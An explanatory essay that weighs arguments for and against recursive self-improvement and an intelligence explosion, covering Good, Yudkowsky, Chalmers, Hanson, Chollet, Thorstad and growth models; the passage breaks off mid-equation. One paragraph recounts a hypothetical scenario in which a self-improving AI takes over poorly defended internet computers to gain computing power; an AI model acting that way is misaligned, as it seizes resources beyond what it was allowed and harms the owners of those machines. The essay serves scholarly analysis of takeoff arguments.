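# Recursive self-improvement as a thought experiment, and the objection that it assumes real-world hurdles away

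## The argument that a self-improving machine would soon surpass everyone

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system helps build a more capable successor, which then does the same. Since the 1960s, some mathematicians, philosophers and AI researchers have argued that this process would speed up, because each new system would be better than its maker at building AI. The resulting rapidly accelerating growth in AI capability is usually called an intelligence explosion. Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond that level. Writers on takeoff disagree mostly about its speed, with guesses ranging from hours to decades.

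For most of its history the argument was a pure thought experiment, because no AI system could do meaningful AI research, but that has changed. *When AI builds itself*, an essay Anthropic published in June 2026, reported that the company's Claude models were writing more than 80 percent of the code that went into its codebase. But people still mostly apply the old reasoning to such figures.

### From Good to the seed AI

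In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human being, however clever. He argued that because "the design of machines is one of these intellectual activities", such a machine could design better machines than people can. He concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'", which would leave human intelligence far behind.

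That is nearly the whole argument. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), points out that Good leaves the repetition implicit, though each new machine has to design a better one in turn. Good also gives no reason why an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. A machine might be able to design a better machine but lack the means to build it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who has written on the subject since the 1990s, turned Good's remark into something like a research programme. In the early 2000s he used the name "seed AI" for a program designed from the outset to understand, modify and improve itself. He thought a program without real intelligence could make only small mechanical tweaks to its own code, so human programmers would do nearly all the work in the early stages. Later, if things went well, each improvement would let the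 program find enough new ones to keep improving without the programmers.

In a December 2008 blog post, *Recursive Self-Improvement*, Yudkowsky tried to explain how this kind of growth differs from other kinds. Suppose someone owns a bond and spends the interest every year. The total interest they have received grows linearly, from $10 to $20 to $30. If they use the interest to buy more bonds, the total grows exponentially. In symbols, *y* = *f*(*t*), where output depends only on how much time has passed, becomes d*y*/d*t* = *f*(*y*), where the rate of growth depends on the current amount. He argued that humans have improved their knowledge, tools and institutions with brains that stayed more or less the same, whereas an AI that finds a better algorithm for storing memories, and uses it itself, has improved the system that makes the improvements.

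Yudkowsky recognized that a program's ability to improve itself does not guarantee fast progress. A compiler, which translates a programmer's code into machine instructions, gets only one boost in speed from optimizing its own code. EURISKO, a program of the early 1980s that could revise its own rules of thumb, made some useful revisions and then stopped making progress. Yudkowsky compared self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction. If each neutron releases 0.9994 further neutrons on average, the reaction dies away; at 1.0006, it keeps growing. He concluded that self-improvement should either level off or grow explosively, on a timescale of "weeks or hours". In his view, a steady pace in between, like that of human progress, would require exactly the right law of diminishing returns.

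His main evidence that a self-improving machine would soon surpass everyone came from evolution. A human brain is only about three times as large as one would expect in a primate of our size, and the steps towards it did not take hominid evolution progressively longer. He argued that the search for better brains therefore met no diminishing returns up to the human level. This is some evidence about how hard minds are to improve, but weaker evidence about AI research, where every trial requires chips and money. Natural selection ran its trials on living animals for hundreds of millions of years without anyone having to pay for them.

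Yudkowsky did consider computing power in a post the following day. He imagined an AI on a thousand processors, improving itself so slowly that the changes it has already planned would take fifty years. It then takes over the poorly defended computers on the internet, or rents many more, and ten thousand times the computing power makes it perhaps ten times faster. In this story, a clever enough program can get around a shortage of hardware. The story was easier to believe in 2008 than it is now, when frontier models (the most capable of their day) train on specialised chips in data centres and a hijacked home computer is a poor substitute.

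### The argument in numbered premises

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, wrote the argument out step by step, so that an opponent would have to say which step fails. He used "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. In slightly plainer words, his version runs:

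1. Before long there will be human-level AI, absent defeaters.
2. If there is human-level AI, then soon afterwards there will be AI beyond the human level, absent defeaters.
3. If there is AI beyond the human level, then soon afterwards there will be AI far beyond it, absent defeaters.
4. Therefore, before too long, there will be AI far beyond the human level, absent defeaters.

Chalmers's timing is loose, with "before long" meaning within centuries and "soon" meaning within decades. He said he would be surprised to see human-level AI by 2040. A shortage that delayed progress by ten years would contradict Yudkowsky's forecast but not Chalmers's conclusion.

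Chalmers gave two arguments that people could build human-level AI. The first is that the brain is a machine, which people will in time be able to simulate closely. The second is that blind evolution produced human intelligence, so deliberate design should produce it faster. To argue that AI would then surpass the human level, he relied on "extendible methods", ways of making intelligence that people can easily improve. Having children produces human-level intelligence, but it isn't extendible, because nobody knows how to improve it to produce geniuses. If programmers write an AI or train one by machine learning, however, they can probably improve the program or the training soon afterwards.

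The step from there to AI far beyond the human level is Good's argument, and the conclusion depends mostly on this step. In Chalmers's version, the first AI more intelligent than its creator makes another that is better by at least the same margin, and so on. This works only if greater intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems, which Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis.

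The outcome depends heavily on whether the gains shrink from one generation to the next. If every generation is 10 percent better than the one before, the 49th is more than a hundred times as good as the starting point. If the gains instead halve each time (10 percent, then 5, then 2.5), the total improvement never exceeds about 21 percent. Chalmers gives this halving series himself and considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious obstacle within the design process. He replies that small differences in ability seem to produce very large differences in what people design: Turing helped to invent the computer, while an average person would have designed nothing comparable. The example shows that talent matters a great deal at one moment, but it is little evidence that the next increase in talent will produce as much. Turing also did not build computers alone.

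Chalmers shows that the argument works for any ability, as long as having more of it lets a system create others with even more. The argument therefore doesn't require a single thing called intelligence. His example is programming ability, and he leaves open whether an explosion in it would also increase other abilities, such as skill in science or politics.

Chalmers takes a separate argument, about speed, from an essay that Yudkowsky wrote in 1996. Suppose that computing speed doubles with every two years of work, and that the workers are programs running on the newest computers. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year, then six months, then three. If this continues, the intervals sum to four years, by which time speed has gone to infinity. Nobody takes the infinity literally, since physics forbids it, and Yudkowsky later called his old slogan naive. The sum also counts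 only the time that designers spend thinking. It omits the time needed to manufacture the chips, which does not halve when the designers think twice as fast.

### What "absent defeaters" sets aside

Every line of Chalmers's argument carries the proviso "absent defeaters". He defines a defeater as anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from exercising a capacity they have to create intelligent systems. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, writing on the website of IEET, a think tank on emerging technology, read the phrase more broadly, as covering anything that might get in the way. In his paper, Chalmers explicitly rejects that reading because it would reduce the conclusion to the nearly trivial claim that there will be superintelligence unless something prevents it.

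Chalmers sorts defeaters into two kinds. Motivational defeaters are cases where people or machines could build the next system but don't, either because they don't want to or because somebody stops them. He considers these the most likely. Situational defeaters are unfavourable circumstances, such as limits on resources or a disaster like nuclear war.

Chalmers discusses resource limits in a few sentences. He grants that most feedback loops in nature "run out of steam" because they lack something like energy, and that the same could happen to self-improving machines. But he replies that foreseeable energy supplies will probably last for many generations of AI, and that the machines will probably find new ones. He says much the same about money and other social resources. He gives no figures and does not discuss chips, training data or laboratory time. Leaving these out was less of an oversight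 in 2010 than it would be today, because Chalmers believed then that the main bottleneck was software, as nobody had come close to the right algorithms.

In a footnote, Chalmers concedes that a resource shortage could also be classified as a missing capacity rather than a defeater, and adds that the choice will not matter much for his purposes. It matters a lot for the present dispute. If a shortage of chips is a defeater, then all of Chalmers's premises can be true in a world where no explosion happens. If it is a missing capacity, then it counts directly against the proportionality thesis, because a more intelligent system without more chips may be no better at producing successors. The shortage remains an obstacle under either classification. Chalmers accepts that defenders of the argument still have to show that no such obstacle will stop the process, and he makes only a brief start on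 showing it.

### How a frontier model gets built

To see where the shortages might bite, it helps to know what making a frontier model involves. Anthropic divides the work into engineering (writing code, setting up the machines, watching over the training) and research (choosing experiments, interpreting the results, deciding what to try next). Roughly in order, it goes like this:

1. A researcher has an idea for getting more out of training: a change in the design of the network, say, or in the rule that adjusts its internal numbers. Good ideas may get harder to find, and picking them out takes judgement, which Anthropic described in June 2026 as the main gap left between Claude and its human researchers.
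2. Somebody writes the code. At the leading companies that somebody is now usually an AI system.
3. The team trains small models with the change and without it, and compares them. What works in a small model may fail in a large one, so promising ideas go on to bigger and dearer trials. Each trial ties up chips and takes time, no matter how quickly the idea came.
4. The team gathers data: text, images and code, and also tasks on which a program or a person can check the answer. Good data can run short, and for many kinds of work no quick check exists.
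5. The team combines the changes that survived and starts the final training run, which occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months. Those chips come out of factories, run on electricity and cost a great deal of money.

The finished model then works on the next one, which completes the loop. If the next round needs new hardware, or knowledge that only a laboratory can supply, it must also include physical experiments.

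*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Tom Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three uses of computing power, or compute, in this sequence. Training compute goes into the final models, experimental compute goes into testing ideas, and inference compute runs the trained models. The supply of inference compute therefore limits how many artificial researchers a company can keep at work and how fast they think. Any of the three could become a bottleneck, a scarce input that holds back the whole process however much the others improve. They also compete for chips, because a chip that is running an AI researcher is not available to run the researcher's experiment.

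Companies can get more from the chips they already have by raising algorithmic efficiency, which means reducing the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms cut the computing power needed to train a model that predicts text equally well by a factor of 700, or roughly two and a half times a year. In the simplest self-improvement loop, better algorithms yield a more capable model from the same training compute, and that model helps to find still better algorithms. If this loop were strong enough to produce an intelligence explosion with the stock of chips held fixed, the result would be a software-only explosion.

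One common measure of an AI model's capability is its time horizon. The evaluation group METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, most of them in software, and then gives AI models the same tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. According to Anthropic's essay, Claude Opus 3 had a time horizon of about four minutes in March 2024, Claude Sonnet 3.7 reached an hour and a half a year later, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached twelve hours a year after that. A model with a twelve-hour horizon still cannot be relied on to complete a day's work. The measure also needs tasks longer than the model can handle, and by 2026 METR was running short of them.

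The research group Epoch AI publishes the other measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests) into a single score for each model by estimating the benchmark difficulties and model abilities that together fit the results. An old model can therefore be compared with a new one even if they were never given the same test. The ECI does not measure how much more AI research a model gets done for each extra point.

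Whether growth in intelligence looks like an explosion depends on the scale used to measure it. Chalmers noted that an explosion on one measure of intelligence will almost certainly disappear on some rescaled measure, perhaps a logarithmic one. For example, a time horizon that doubles every four months looks explosive when plotted in hours, but is a straight line when plotted as the number of doublings.

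### Three claims under one name

People use "recursive self-improvement" for claims of very different strength. The weakest is that AI helps with AI research, which is already happening. Ord uses the term this broadly, to include cases where humans still do almost all the work and cases where the gains soon taper off.

A stronger claim is that AI will do all of the research without humans. Anthropic reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for a system that autonomously designs and develops its own successor, "given enough compute". According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark put the chance of an AI fully training its successor by the end of 2028 at over 60 percent. The same article also applies the term to AI that merely contributes to faster research, so both meanings were in the news within a month that spring. Cunningham and colleagues add that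 even if AI could automate research, regulation or slow adoption might keep people in their jobs.

The strongest claim is that progress would then keep speeding up without limit. Cunningham and colleagues call the nearest thing to this a self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress keeps getting faster with no growth in outside inputs such as people and chips. They reserve "intelligence explosion" for the more extreme case of capability reaching infinity in finite time. Full automation does not guarantee a self-sustaining acceleration. A company could hand all its research to machines and still see progress slow because improvements had become harder to find or the machines had too few chips. Full automation is not strictly required either, since the definition only requires the number of human researchers to stay fixed, and that number can be above zero. An acceleration that sustains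 itself for a while may also stop. Good went from a machine that can design better machines to an explosion in a single sentence, which Cunningham and colleagues cite as an example of confusing the two.

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022), the philosopher David Thorstad calls the growth assumptions behind the argument scientifically implausible and finds Chalmers's defence of them inadequate. Other critics object that building a successor takes computing power, data, experiments and physical equipment as well as a clever designer, and that those who predict a takeoff never explain how the machine would get them. The critics say these forecasters assume that enough intelligence will overcome any shortage, which is what they set out to prove.

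## Does the argument assume what it has to prove?

An argument begs the question when one of its premises takes the conclusion for granted, so anyone who doubts the conclusion has no reason to accept the premise. For example, a man begs the question if his only evidence that he is honest is his own word, even though he may well be honest.

People who accuse believers in an intelligence explosion of begging the question often have a different fault in mind. An imaginary case helps to separate the accusations. Suppose an AI system running a company's research has a hundred ideas for improving its successor but only enough chips to test five a month, so it is short of experimental results. Someone who expects a takeoff says the system will get past the shortage by becoming smarter. A critic answers that the system can only become smarter by finding out which ideas work, which requires the results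 it lacks.

### Three charges against one story

The critic might mean that the story is circular: the shortage ends because the system has become smarter, which it did because the shortage ended. This objection would succeed if the system needed all the missing results before it could improve at all. But it gets five results a month, and if those make it slightly better at choosing what to test, it will learn more from the next five. Compound interest works the same way and isn't circular. The reasoning is circular only if someone explains an improvement by an ability that the system gained from that same improvement.

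The critic might instead mean that a premise is missing. Five results a month make the system better, but the story leaves out how much better, and whether the next improvement takes more experiments than the last. Suppose each version learns 10 percent more from an experiment than the version before it, while each improvement takes 20 percent more learning to find. Then every round lasts about 9 percent longer than the last, and progress slows. If the two figures are swapped, every round is about 8 percent shorter than the last, and progress speeds up. The story is compatible with both outcomes. A defender can repair this fault by stating what has to be true of each hurdle and giving evidence for it.

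The remaining objection is that nobody has explained how a smarter system would get past the shortage. Proponents trust that it would find a way. Such trust is sometimes reasonable, as when investors back a good research team without knowing what it will discover.

Good's original argument is not circular, because it starts from a machine that already designs machines better than people do. But it is flawed because it omits the premise that such a machine could also get its successor built and tested.

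### UberTool

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky debated takeoff in several weeks of blog posts, later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013). Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool Corp, which has found a set of tools that improve one another, with type A helping to improve type B, B helping to improve C, and so on back to A. The company wants millions from investors to fund a burst of mutual improvement. It plans to keep the main improvements to itself until its costs are low enough for it to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince a venture capitalist that the plan had even a tiny chance of working.

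He tested the idea against history. Cycles of tools that improve tools are common, and by his account they usually run out quickly. He counted at most three in human history that had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy. He thought the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart had come closest to trying the UberTool plan. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools for thinking, and in 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing. By the early 1970s Engelbart had lost most of his funding, and the team dispersed.

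Hanson doubted that a trip through time to see modern software would have helped Engelbart much. He argued that most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually build up across a large community of makers and users. A reader of his post on the blog Overcoming Bias added that selling such a system also takes marketing, luck, timing and managerial ability. The reader thought business sense seemed to be one of the group's weak points.

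Yudkowsky replied that a computer mouse is not recursive enough. Being able to cut and paste helps a writer with the typing, but most of the work of writing is thinking of good sentences, and the mouse doesn't make the brain better at that. If Engelbart overestimated tenfold how much of the work was struggling with the typewriter, an expected improvement of 20 percent becomes 2 percent. Depending on outsiders reduces the gain further. If a team produces only 1 percent of the progress it uses, a 50 percent rise in its own productivity increases that progress by only half a percent. Yudkowsky wrote that things would be different if the tool were itself a mind and could take over more and more of the thinking that the outside world had been doing.

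This explains Engelbart's failure well, but the same arithmetic applies to an AI company. If it automates all its programming but still buys its chips and electricity from others, its gains compound only through the part of the work it does itself. Yudkowsky noted that a software inventor has to go to Intel for hardware and to the electric company for power. He considered molecular nanotechnology as a way past these physical hurdles, since machines that build things atom by atom could do much of their own manufacturing. But somebody has to invent it first, and he expected that to come late. He guessed that bringing the AI to a critical point would take some number of years, and that it would then improve a further hundredfold to millionfold before it had nanotechnology, so it would depend on its suppliers all that time.

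In his closing post Hanson, an economist, complained that there was not much of a core argument to answer. He took Yudkowsky to be predicting growth of more than twenty orders of magnitude in about a week. Yudkowsky objected to the figure and held that his argument would still work if the takeoff lasted two years. Hanson's main objection was to the mathematics, and it amounts to saying that the argument is missing a premise. He wrote that if you pick two things that speed each other up and "leave everything else out including diminishing returns", the equations can suggest growth to infinity. In practice, he argued, dozens of factors develop together, and the usual result is exponential growth.

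Yudkowsky answered that diminishing returns would come eventually, but not near the human level. Human thinking has so many visible flaws, such as clinging to silly ideas and chasing false leads, that he expected correcting them to speed up the mental part of science at least a thousandfold. Hanson replied that he could tell when a car's bumper was too heavy without having any idea how to make a car. Hanson's argument is stronger, because the flaws are good evidence that minds much better than ours are possible, but we can infer little from them about how much work it takes to build one.

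Hanson held to this view after the two debated in person. In *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011*, he still thought it "quite unlikely" that one team could find a design powerful enough to take it from tiny to ruling the world in a few weeks. He doubted that the change would be so fast or that so few people would control it, but he granted that superintelligence itself was plausible. This surprised another economist, Bryan Caplan, who objected on Econlib (2013) that observation is a better way to learn about the world than imagination. In the imaginary case, this means the system cannot think its way to the missing results and has to run the tests.

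### Chollet, Chiang and the chimpanzees

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the Keras neural-network library, made the broadest version of the objection in his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. He argued that intelligence is always one part of a larger system that includes a body, tools, other people and a culture, so improving the brain alone is like speeding up a factory's conveyor belt and expecting more goods to come out. When one part of a system improves itself, he wrote, the other parts "inevitably start acting as bottlenecks". He also pointed to science, which he considers the closest thing we have to a self-improving AI. In his judgement, physics advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as it did between 1900 and 1950.

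In the AI Podcast Clips interview *François Chollet*, Chollet said that recursive self-improvement is real and that people can speed up any kind of problem-solving. But he claims that a new bottleneck then appears somewhere else.

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang also attacked the idea in a 2021 New Yorker essay, *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter*. According to Olsen, in *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*, Chiang criticized what is left implicit in the worry that programs will endlessly design better versions of themselves. Criticizing an argument for an unstated assumption is different from calling it circular. An unstated assumption can be true, so the criticism has force only if the critic also gives some reason to doubt the assumption.

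Yudkowsky went through Chollet's essay almost line by line in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where he works. He repeatedly asked why Chollet's arguments do not also rule out human beings. A chimpanzee's intelligence depends on its body, its surroundings and other chimpanzees, just as ours does. Somebody who had watched only chimpanzees could have concluded that no primate would ever get far beyond them, yet humans walked on the Moon.

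This answers the claim of "impossibility", because large gains in ability have happened at least once despite dependence on an environment. It doesn't establish how fast such gains can come, a question that one of Chollet's own examples bears on. He imagines a highly gifted person born ten thousand years ago, who would never have learned to read. Nobody at that time could have built a rocket, however gifted. Humans had brains capable of a Moon landing for thousands of years before one happened, while they accumulated the necessary tools and knowledge.

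Yudkowsky thinks a machine could accumulate knowledge much faster than people do. Every human child starts from nothing, whereas a program can be copied with its knowledge intact. His best example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that started from scratch and, by playing against itself for three days, learned to play Go far better than any human. Human players had built up their knowledge over many generations. He adds that Garry Kasparov once beat thousands of chess players who coordinated their moves online under the lead of four masters, which suggests that people do not combine their thinking very efficiently. Hanson's thousands of small insights may therefore not require thousands of people.

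These examples refute the claim that no single system can outdo what a whole civilization has learned about a problem. They are weaker evidence that a system could overcome a shortage of experiments. The rules of Go are complete and known, so AlphaGo Zero could play as many games as it needed inside a computer and learn immediately who had won. A system doing AI research has to run training experiments, which tie up scarce chips. Yudkowsky saw no sharp line between learning Go and learning to do science, and perhaps there is none, but each of these experiments takes far more computing power than a game of Go.

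He argued that smart agents deliberately work around bottlenecks in general, often successfully, and that otherwise the world economy would have run out of wheat in 1200 instead of growing ever since. This evidence doesn't depend on any assumption about AI. People have repeatedly found ways past shortages that looked final. But they took years or centuries to do it, during which the world economy mostly grew by a few percent a year or less. A two-year takeoff requires the next shortages to be overcome much faster than the old ones were.

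Elsewhere in the reply, Yudkowsky explicitly allowed for bottlenecks. He guessed that if AI researchers' brains ran a thousand times faster, with access to computers but no new experiments in physics or biology, AI might progress only fifty times as fast, because the researchers would have to make do with smaller experiments. That would still fit fifty years of work into one. If the computers ran a thousand times faster instead, he thought progress would speed up at most fivefold. He gave no data for either figure, but he did not assume bottlenecks away, since he expected them to remove 95 percent of the speed-up in the first case.

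### Predicting the win without the moves

Critics often ask exactly how the machine would get past a given shortage. Defenders often answer with an analogy to chess. When a world champion plays a beginner, anyone can predict who will win, but almost nobody can predict every move, because that would require being as strong as the champion. They conclude that it is unfair to demand the machine's exact steps, because a good forecast doesn't need them.

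Yudkowsky makes this point with the example of an air conditioner. Someone in 1517 who saw the design of an air conditioner with a compressor would not recognize it as a way to cool a house, because they would not know how the temperature of a gas depends on its pressure. Similarly, people who list the ways to overcome a shortage may leave out the one that a smarter mind would use. Yudkowsky had already argued in the 2008 debate that anyone who builds a mind smarter than their own should expect it to surprise them.

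This is a good reply to a critic who reasons that no way past a hurdle exists because nobody can think of one, but it does not show that a way exists. We trust the forecast about the chess champion because we have seen thousands of games between strong and weak players, all under the same rules, and because both players start with the same pieces. If the champion has fewer pieces, the forecast becomes less reliable. Even the strongest player cannot checkmate a lone king with only a king and a bishop, because no checkmate position exists with those pieces. A champion might never let the game reach that point, but an AI company has to start with the chips, suppliers and laboratories that exist.

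The air conditioner example has the same limitation. Even if the person in 1517 learned the missing physics and accepted the design, they would still need accurately made metal parts, a suitable refrigerant, and a motor with a power source. The knowledge would remove one obstacle immediately, but overcoming the others would take years of building.

It is therefore reasonable to forecast that intelligence will overcome a hurdle if better ideas would remove it, as with slow code or a wasteful training method, especially if people have removed similar hurdles before. The forecast is weaker when a physical input is missing. A better idea may reduce the amount needed or suggest a substitute, but somebody usually still has to dig, build or wait. The writer Kevin Kelly, who calls the belief that thinking alone solves problems "thinkism", and the AI researcher Tim Dettmers, who writes about the limits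 of chips, both base their arguments on this difference.

A shortage of experimental results falls somewhere in between. A smarter system may learn more from each test or skip tests whose outcome it can work out, so it's fair to expect it to ease the shortage somewhat, even if we don't know how. But some facts about large models can be learned only by training one. Yudkowsky sometimes neglects this. He comes closest to circularity in the exchange when he asks Chollet to "suppose an agent is smart enough" to design proteins to order, and then asks why it would still need most of the human economy. If becoming that smart takes years of laboratory results, the supposition skips the stage the critics are asking about.

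### Thorstad on what the growth claims lack

Thorstad has made the most careful case that the argument is missing a premise. He called the growth assumptions "implausible" in a 2022 draft, but "undersupported" in the version published in *Philosophical Studies* in 2024. The later claim is weaker and easier to defend.

Much of Thorstad's case rests on how much growth the argument requires. A thousandfold increase in intelligence would take almost 350 years at 2 percent growth a year, and twenty years if intelligence doubled every two years. Most writers on the subject argue for faster growth, usually hyperbolic growth, which reaches infinity at a definite date. In one model in *Superintelligence*, the 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, passes a thousand times its starting level at 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Thorstad compares this with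 world population, which rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. In a well-known model from 1960, population reaches infinity in 2026, but forecasters now expect it to level off at around 11 billion. Fast growth at one time is poor evidence of fast growth later, and he thinks claims this extraordinary need correspondingly strong evidence.

Thorstad looks for that evidence in Chalmers and Bostrom. Chalmers needed support for his proportionality thesis, that design ability keeps pace with intelligence. His first reason was that a 10 percent gain would probably lead to breakthroughs worth more than 10 percent, which Thorstad says repeats the claim. His second reason compared Turing with an average person. Thorstad objects that Turing worked at the start of computing, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries. He also doubts that the example is about intelligence, since many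 of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing computers. Chalmers could drop the word "intelligence" and speak only of design ability, but he would then have to show that Turing's lead in that ability was small and that the machines Turing designed could themselves design something.

Bostrom models the rate at which a system's intelligence grows as the design effort going into it, weighted for quality, divided by its "recalcitrance", the effort that each further unit of intelligence requires: d*I*/d*t* = *D*/*R*. Suppose that the AI does the designing itself, so that *D* grows in proportion to *I*. If *R* stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially, perhaps quite slowly. For intelligence to reach infinity in finite time, Bostrom assumes that *R* falls as intelligence rises, in proportion to 1/*I*. The equation then becomes d*I*/d*t*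 = *I*², apart from a constant.

Bostrom offers several scenarios in which improvement might become easier in this way. People might simplify the first computer copy of a human brain, feed a system the whole Library of Congress, or run it on more hardware. Thorstad accepts that such things could happen but sees no reason to think they would keep growth going for long. Bostrom also suggests that a single clever insight into software might produce superintelligence, or that an AI might cross some threshold of general reasoning and then rapidly improve itself. Thorstad calls both restatements of the "core hope". The charge of begging the question fits here if Bostrom means them as evidence, but not if he is only describing what might happen.

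Bostrom also argues from history that if computers doubled in capacity every 18 months while the effort put into them stayed roughly the same, the effort needed for each added unit must have fallen as 1/*I*. Thorstad points out that research effort actually grew, and that keeping chips improving at the old rate took eighteen times as much of it in 2014 as in 1971. Thorstad also objects that better chips do not amount to proportionally greater intelligence. The best circuits had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent.

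The correction about effort weakens the argument less than Thorstad suggests. Doubling every two years from 1971 to 2014 multiplies the number of transistors by about three million. Even though effort rose eighteenfold, the effort per added transistor fell enormously, and Bostrom's equation would still go to infinity if transistors were a fair measure of intelligence. Thorstad's case therefore depends on his claim that they are not a fair measure. He supports it with a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, in which exponential increases in computing power brought only linear improvements.

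This evidence depends partly on the scale used. Chess and Go players are ranked on the Elo scale, where every 400 points multiplies the odds of winning by ten, so a steady rise in points is an exponential rise in odds. In 2024 Thorstad asked his opponents to name a plausible measure on which performance had grown exponentially, and said nobody had done so. METR's time horizon, which has risen steeply since then, is now an obvious candidate. But its rise does not show whether a longer time horizon brings a proportionate gain in the ability to improve AI, the premise Bostrom and Chalmers need.

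### What the sceptics have to show

Yudkowsky makes a fair countercharge against the critics. Showing that progress needs some amount of a thing, he says, does not show that it needs a large amount, or so much that it slows everything down. The critic in the imaginary case has shown that the system needs experimental results, but not that five a month is too few. If five are enough to produce a much better system, there is still a shortage, but relieving it would change little.

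Critics fairly often assume what they have to prove. Chollet said that human brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI, but gave no evidence that faster researchers would leave the pace unchanged. Thorstad warns that progress in software may stall if today's algorithms are already close to the best possible, but he does not show that they are. The savings in computing power since GPT-2 suggest that at least the algorithms of 2019 were not close to the best possible.

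A bottleneck can also slow a process without stopping it. Thorstad borrows a calculation from the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues. If nine-tenths of the steps in an algorithm become faster and the remaining tenth does not, the whole algorithm can run at most ten times as fast. Thorstad uses this to show that a single bottleneck is enough to slow growth, and later writes that one would be enough to "halt" an intelligence explosion. That is a fair objection to infinite growth, but a limit is reassuring only if it is also low. If AI research ran ten times as fast, a decade of progress would take a year, and most people would call that a takeoff of some kind.

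The burden of proof depends on what each side claims. Anyone who predicts an intelligence explosion has to argue that the hurdles will not stop it, and anyone who calls one impossible, as Chollet did, has to argue that they will. Thorstad mostly claims only that the case for an explosion lacks support, so he can make his case without showing that any particular hurdle would prevent one. He has more to prove when he adds that it should be uncontroversial that the hypothesis is false.

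The classic argument isn't circular, although a few passages written in its defense are. The objection that nobody has named the means of overcoming the hurdles fails in general, because a forecast can be sound without naming them, but it keeps some force where a physical input is missing. The objection that a premise is missing succeeds, because neither Good nor Chalmers gave evidence that the feedback from greater intelligence would be strong enough to overcome each shortage. Chalmers's qualification "absent defeaters" at least shows where some of that evidence is needed. Each hurdle would need its own evidence, since a record of finding better algorithms is little evidence of how quickly anyone can build a chip factory.

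## How strong the feedback must be when improvements get harder to find

A self-improving system speeds up only if its ability to find improvements grows faster than the difficulty of finding them, as the example of the imaginary company with five experiments a month showed.

Bostrom's ratio of design effort to recalcitrance covers both effects, but it can't be used to make predictions until someone specifies how recalcitrance changes. Without that, anyone can fit it to any history of progress by choosing the recalcitrance afterwards. In a 2013 paper, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky called the unknown quantity "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much thinking ability a system gains by using its existing ability to improve itself. He proposed that each side write its assumed returns as a formula and say which formulas were already inconsistent with history.

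### What if designing machines is like chess?

The computer scientist Ed Felten proposed a pessimistic formula in a January 2018 post for CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton. Chess programs had gained rating points at a nearly constant rate for more than thirty years, while the computing power and algorithms behind them improved exponentially. Felten supposed that designing machines might be similar, with a machine's skill as a designer rising only with the logarithm of its intelligence. Growth would then follow d*I*/d*t* = log *I*, and after a time *T* intelligence would have grown to roughly *T* log *T*. Between time 100 and time 1,000 it would grow about fifteenfold, compared with tenfold for linear growth. The machine would improve itself and get better at doing so, but too slowly for the result to be called an explosion.

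Felten considered such diminishing returns very plausible but said that nobody can know for sure. Some readers objected that the steady rise in ratings is misleading because the Elo scale is logarithmic. Felten answered in CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018) that the rise would soon end on any scale. By one estimate, AlphaZero would already score about 36 percent against a perfect player, a gap of about 100 Elo points, or two years of progress at the usual rate. This is a good answer for chess, where perfect play sets a limit, but nobody knows of a similar limit just above today's AI systems.

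AI research's own track record fits the logarithm badly. If the rate of improvement in algorithmic efficiency grew only with the logarithm of research effort, tripling the effort every year would make efficiency grow roughly with the square of time. By the estimate Cunningham and colleagues use, the efficiency of training language models has instead tripled every year. Returns may be diminishing, but much less steeply than Felten feared.

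### The condition in the Jones model

Economists have a standard way to describe research that gets harder. Charles Jones published it in 1995 to explain economic growth, and most recent work on self-improving AI starts from it. Let *A* be algorithmic efficiency and *L* the amount of research labour. With ^ marking a power, the speed of progress is

d*A*/d*t* = δ · *L*^λ · *A*^(1−β)

Here δ is a constant for how productive researchers are. The exponent λ is at most 1, and below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work, so that doubling their number less than doubles their progress. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. A fixed team could improve efficiency by the same percentage every year if β were zero, but with any positive β the percentage shrinks each year.

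In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that β is positive in fields from farming to semiconductors, where steady growth has needed more and more research. If the number of researchers stays fixed, growth in this model always slows.

Now suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, *K*. If efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many artificial researchers, so *L* = *K* · *A*. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

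d*A*/d*t* = δ · *K*^λ · *A*^(1+λ−β)

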